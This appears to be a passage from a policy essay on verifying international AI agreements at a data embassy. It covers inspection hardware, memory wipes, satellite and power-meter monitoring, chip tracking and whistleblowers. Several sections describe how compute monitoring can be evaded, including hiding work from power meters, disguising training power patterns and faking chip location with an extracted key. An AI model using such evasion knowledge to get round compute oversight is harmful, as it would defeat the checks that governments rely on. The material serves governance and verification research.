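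The only parts that both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters that send a copy of the same light signal to each side. This would suit a data embassy, because neither citizens' queries nor model weights would leave the building. But Cankaya presents the system as a draft for others to criticise, and it has weaknesses. Someone would have to watch continuously who entered the hall and what they touched, so Estonia would have to accept a permanent presence rather than a visit of a few days. A faulty memory chip could also cause a failed match, so the two sides would need an agreed way to tell a fault from cheating.

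Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the device that would sit on the cables. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving through the cables. It would not stop the job itself or prevent someone from carrying the results out on a drive, so it would work only alongside physical checks at the door.

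One supporting technique is for inspectors to make a state erase a computer's memory and prove that it has done so, which would ensure that no secret job remains there. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports initial experiments on Nvidia's H200 accelerators and estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to overwrite. Leaving out the disks would reduce this to about 43 minutes, but a model could remain stored on them. Estonia would also have to move any state data elsewhere first, since the wipe would destroy its archives.

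Cryptographic proofs may eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check that an answer came from a particular model. The checker follows random paths back through the network's calculations and tests whether each step is consistent with the model's weights. The method assumes that somebody has already recorded the correct model in a form that nobody can change. The UK–Norway inspectors faced the same problem, because they could follow an object but could not confirm that it was a bomb. Inspectors also cannot learn anything about other jobs on the same chips from a proof about one model's answers.

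*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding to each accelerator a secure processor that would issue receipts for the data it had processed. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The question of who made the secure processor would remain.

Limiting what the hall can do may fit managed access best, because inspectors would then have less to find out about what it has done. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the connections by examining cables and switches, without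 seeing any code or data. Estonia would have to give up large training runs in that hall, which it might accept if it wanted the chips only to run finished models.

As of December 2026, inspectors with full cooperation could count the accelerators in the hall, identify their type, and find widespread, recognisable tampering. With agreed searches and some repeated work, they could also catch a careless cheat. They could not yet show a distrustful rival that a well-resourced state had trained nothing in secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar judgement by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding level of AI audit, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

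Finding inspectors could also be difficult. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It also expects inspection rules for AI to need constant revision, whereas the 1997 rules for chemical inspections still largely work.

No trial inspection of an AI data centre appears to have been published. Belfield proposes that an international AI agency run trials only after it has developed its safeguards and begun monitoring, but two friendly governments could start much sooner. They could use a public model and invented registers instead of real secrets, just as Britain and Norway used cobalt instead of plutonium. Letting the hosts try to cheat would be most useful, and neither UK–Norway exercise did this.

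## What can be verified from outside the premises

If a guest state refuses entry, inspectors can still photograph the building, read the host's electricity meter, trace chip sales and talk to people who have worked inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mainly by researchers at RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check a state's large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

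Refusing entry would rule out most of the technical methods, which need equipment in or beside the machines. Some power measurement would still be possible, because the host can meter the cable before it reaches the protected room. The RAND-led paper treats satellite images, suppliers' records and building plans only as supplements, since a determined state could get round them. But it was partly about finding secret data centres. A data embassy has a known address, and the host normally controls its electricity supply, so outside evidence should be more useful there.

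### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling units' fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and so how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. That implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

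Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if the estimate is 40 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 29 and 56. The analysts often have to guess the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and often don't know who is renting the computers.

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use, and infrared images help to show whether the site is operating, but neither reveals what the computers are doing.

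Satellite imagery works best for large, separate buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. One image classifier it cites recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The imagined Estonian hall of 38,400 H100s would use about 38 megawatts, so its cooling equipment should be easy to see. But if the hall shared its cooling with other tenants, analysts could estimate only the building's total power use.

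Commercial satellite images are already good enough for this work. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An inspectorate would still need to develop its own methods. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

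Photographing a data embassy from space involves no entry, so the inviolability clauses do not prevent it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed the parties to monitor each other by such means and forbade interference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows similar wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In an AI agreement, the ban on interference should cover sites that a party controls abroad as well as those on its own territory.

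Drones would need the host's permission because they fly in its airspace. Estonia might still object that pointing a thermal camera at its room was a search, and Article 3 exempts the premises from search. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they scanned a house from the street with a thermal camera, but it was interpreting the US Constitution. Luxembourg probably has the better argument, because the Estonian clause lists search alongside requisition, attachment and execution, which suggests that it covers officials entering the premises or seizing things.

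### Metered electricity

Reading the host's electricity meter is easier to defend legally. If the meter is outside the protected space, it can be read without entering. The readings are not Estonian archives, because Estonia does not store them on its premises, and a power supply is not a communication.

The readings set an upper limit on how much computing the site has done:

maximum operations = energy in joules × the most operations the chips can perform per joule

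According to NVIDIA's published figures for its current Vera Rubin system, a site that uses 100 megawatts can run 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which together perform up to 7 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A watt is one joule per second, so this is up to 7 × 10^12 operations per joule, including the energy used for the site's overheads.

If the meter shows an average of 10 megawatts over 90 days, the site has used 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 7.8 × 10^13 joules, and can have performed at most 5.4 × 10^26 8-bit operations. The limit depends heavily on the number format, because chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers.

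| Number format | Operations per joule | Upper limit for 10 MW over 90 days | Energy needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 17.4 GWh |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 4.0 GWh |
| 4-bit, for training | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.0 GWh |

An inspector who did not know the format would have to use the last row. A site with Rubin chips that had used well under 2 gigawatt-hours could not have completed a run of 10^26 operations. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2 gigawatt-hours would cost about 200,000 euros, the low end of what Talmazan reported Estonia paying each year for its whole data embassy. Estonia's original backup site therefore very probably could not have hosted such a run.

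The limit needs a safety margin because chips often do more operations per joule when they run somewhat below full speed. It holds only if the meter covers all the site's power, including any from generators, and the inspector has assumed chips at least as efficient as those inside.

A reading above the limit does not show that anyone trained a model, because training and answering queries both use electricity and both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. The 10-megawatt site could have trained a model beyond the threshold, run a chatbot for three months, or simulated the weather.

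Comparing a site's metered power use with its declaration of what it has been running is of limited help, because the energy used per operation can vary widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured about a 25-fold variation on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, depending mainly on the number format and the data.

They then found that even an inspector with a perfect meter, who could confirm the declared work and its format, could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but in their tests they did hide work equal to 41 per cent. More checks and assumptions reduced the bound to about 6 per cent, but the inspector would have to know the chips' clock speed and repeat the declared work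 with Estonia's help.

Variation in a site's power use is more informative than the total. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect this pattern in five minutes at least 96 per cent of the time, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The most effective method of disguising the training kept it undetected for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs, but nearly doubled the computing needed.

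The detection rates come from simulated data centres, although the researchers measured the extra computing by training small language models on a real A100. Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the same alarm. An ordinary billing meter records far too infrequently, often at intervals of 15 minutes or more, so Luxembourg would have to install a faster one. Estonia could object to that meter on the same grounds as it could to a thermal camera. The two states could avoid the dispute by providing for the meter in the hosting agreement.

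### Chip sales and customs records

Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, partly because the chips come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start counting there.

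For a data embassy, the most useful records are the seller's invoices and the customs declarations at the host's border. They can show the type and number of chips delivered, and the host can share its own records without touching Estonia's archives. But they don't show whether the chips are still there, and they may miss chips that the guest state rented, bought second-hand or brought in by diplomatic bag. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that financial intelligence could reveal rentals.

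Customs records are more useful when compared with electricity meter readings. By NVIDIA's figures, each Rubin accelerator accounts for 2.5 kilowatts, so a steady 10 megawatts would run about 4,000 at full speed. If customs had recorded only 2,000, the inspectorate would have good reason to ask what else was using the power. A reading too low for the number of chips recorded would be less informative, because some chips might be switched off or might have left the site.

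### Reports from the chips and the network

Trusted servers in several places could check an accelerator's location by timing its replies. Each server would send a message, and the accelerator would reply with a signature made using a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an accelerator that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. This method could distinguish Luxembourg from Riyadh, but not Estonia's protected room from an ordinary hall next door. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

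Usage reports would be more valuable but depend even more on secure chips. In principle, a chip that runs only approved software could sign a record of every job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expresses doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips would be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. It notes that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed for trustworthy readings from chips did not yet exist.

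Luxembourg could not add a reporting device to Estonia's chips without Estonia's consent. The seller might get that consent earlier, by making location reports a condition of sale. If the reports went to the seller's servers, Article 6 would not protect them as Estonian archives. Estonia could still block future reports at the edge of its network, but a sudden stop in reports would be a reason to investigate.

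Monitoring the network from outside is technically easy, because operators already measure how much data their cables carry. But the most revealing traffic passes between servers inside the hall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts this traffic at around 100 gigabytes a second for each monitored connection. A model can train for weeks in a single hall while sending little data outside it, so light traffic on the external cables shows almost nothing about whether training is under way. Heavy traffic might come from users' queries or from a training run shared with another site. Reading the traffic would breach the protection of communications, and even recording its pattern might.

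### Whistleblowers

People who have worked on a project can reveal its purpose, which no outside instrument can do. Large AI projects have needed many such people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. Suppliers, builders and maintenance staff might also notice a violation.

The paper suggests that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectorate. If every visit lasted the same length of time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also show employees what their employer had declared and ask whether it was true. States could set up this programme quickly because it needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government that chose a few loyal people and told each of them very little. AI may also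 reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

A data embassy is a difficult case because its software staff may all work in the guest's capital. Luxembourg could protect a whistleblower on its own territory, but it could not make Estonia send its engineers for interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. However, that protection would not automatically cover breaches of a separate AI treaty, and EU law leaves national rules on classified information in place.

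An inspectorate can talk to a willing witness without entering the premises, but if the witness brings copies of files, Estonia could demand their return as part of its archives and ask arbitrators to disregard them. In *Bancoult*, the UK Supreme Court allowed a leaked American cable as evidence in 2018, but nothing showed that the cable had come from the embassy's own archive, and it was already public. An inspectorate would be safer using what a witness remembers to decide which questions to put to Estonia.

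### Conditions before handover

The host can learn most before the room becomes inviolable. It approves the building plans, clears imports through customs and decides how much electricity to connect. It can also let international inspectors walk through the empty room, measure it and trace its cables and pipes.

Epoch AI has found blueprints, planned numbers of buildings and details of backup generators in ordinary American permit files. Owners change their plans after filing these documents, so the host should ask for a final set of plans when construction ends and compare them with the building. Backup generators are also an imperfect guide to size, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

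The hosting agreement could also give the protected room its own electricity supply and cooling circuit, both metered outside the walls. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so if the cooling water carried away noticeably more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the room would have another source of power.

The simplest safeguard is a small electricity connection. A 100-kilowatt supply can power ten or twenty racks of ordinary servers. Even at the 4-bit rate, Rubin chips on that supply would need more than two years to complete 10^26 operations. The limit works without anyone seeing inside the room, but the host would have to lower it as chips became more efficient. It is also much less effective against a stricter threshold, since the same chips could reach 10^25 operations in under three months.

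Luxembourg gave up much of this leverage when it handed Estonia its room, but it would regain some if Estonia wanted accelerators, more space or a larger power supply. The two states must agree on the equipment, so Luxembourg could require new meters and delivery records in return for its approval. Saudi Arabia has not yet handed over any hubs under its draft law, so it could include the same conditions in its first treaties.

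### Inspection aims without entry

If the host has set good conditions, an inspectorate can estimate how many accelerators a large hub holds, and probably their type, from customs records, images and electricity use. It can also rule out a large training run at a small site. But it can't confirm that the chips on a list of serial numbers are in the racks.

Monitoring from outside would miss small numbers of undeclared accelerators. In the imagined hall of 1,200 racks, 60 racks of undeclared chips would use about 5 per cent of the electricity, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that amount. Inspectors inside the hall who opened 57 racks at random would probably find at least one of the 60.

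An electricity meter that takes rapid readings, or a whistleblower, might reveal that a hub was training a model. Without either, inspectors could not tell a prohibited training run from heavy chatbot use. They could examine the meters outside the premises as often as the host allowed, but could not check whether anyone had tampered with monitoring devices inside.

Inspectors therefore have much less need to enter a room of state registers on a 100-kilowatt supply than a 38-megawatt AI hall. The register room could not complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year, whatever its owner did inside. The AI hall could complete one within weeks if Estonia replaced its H100s with Rubin chips, and the electricity bill might change little.
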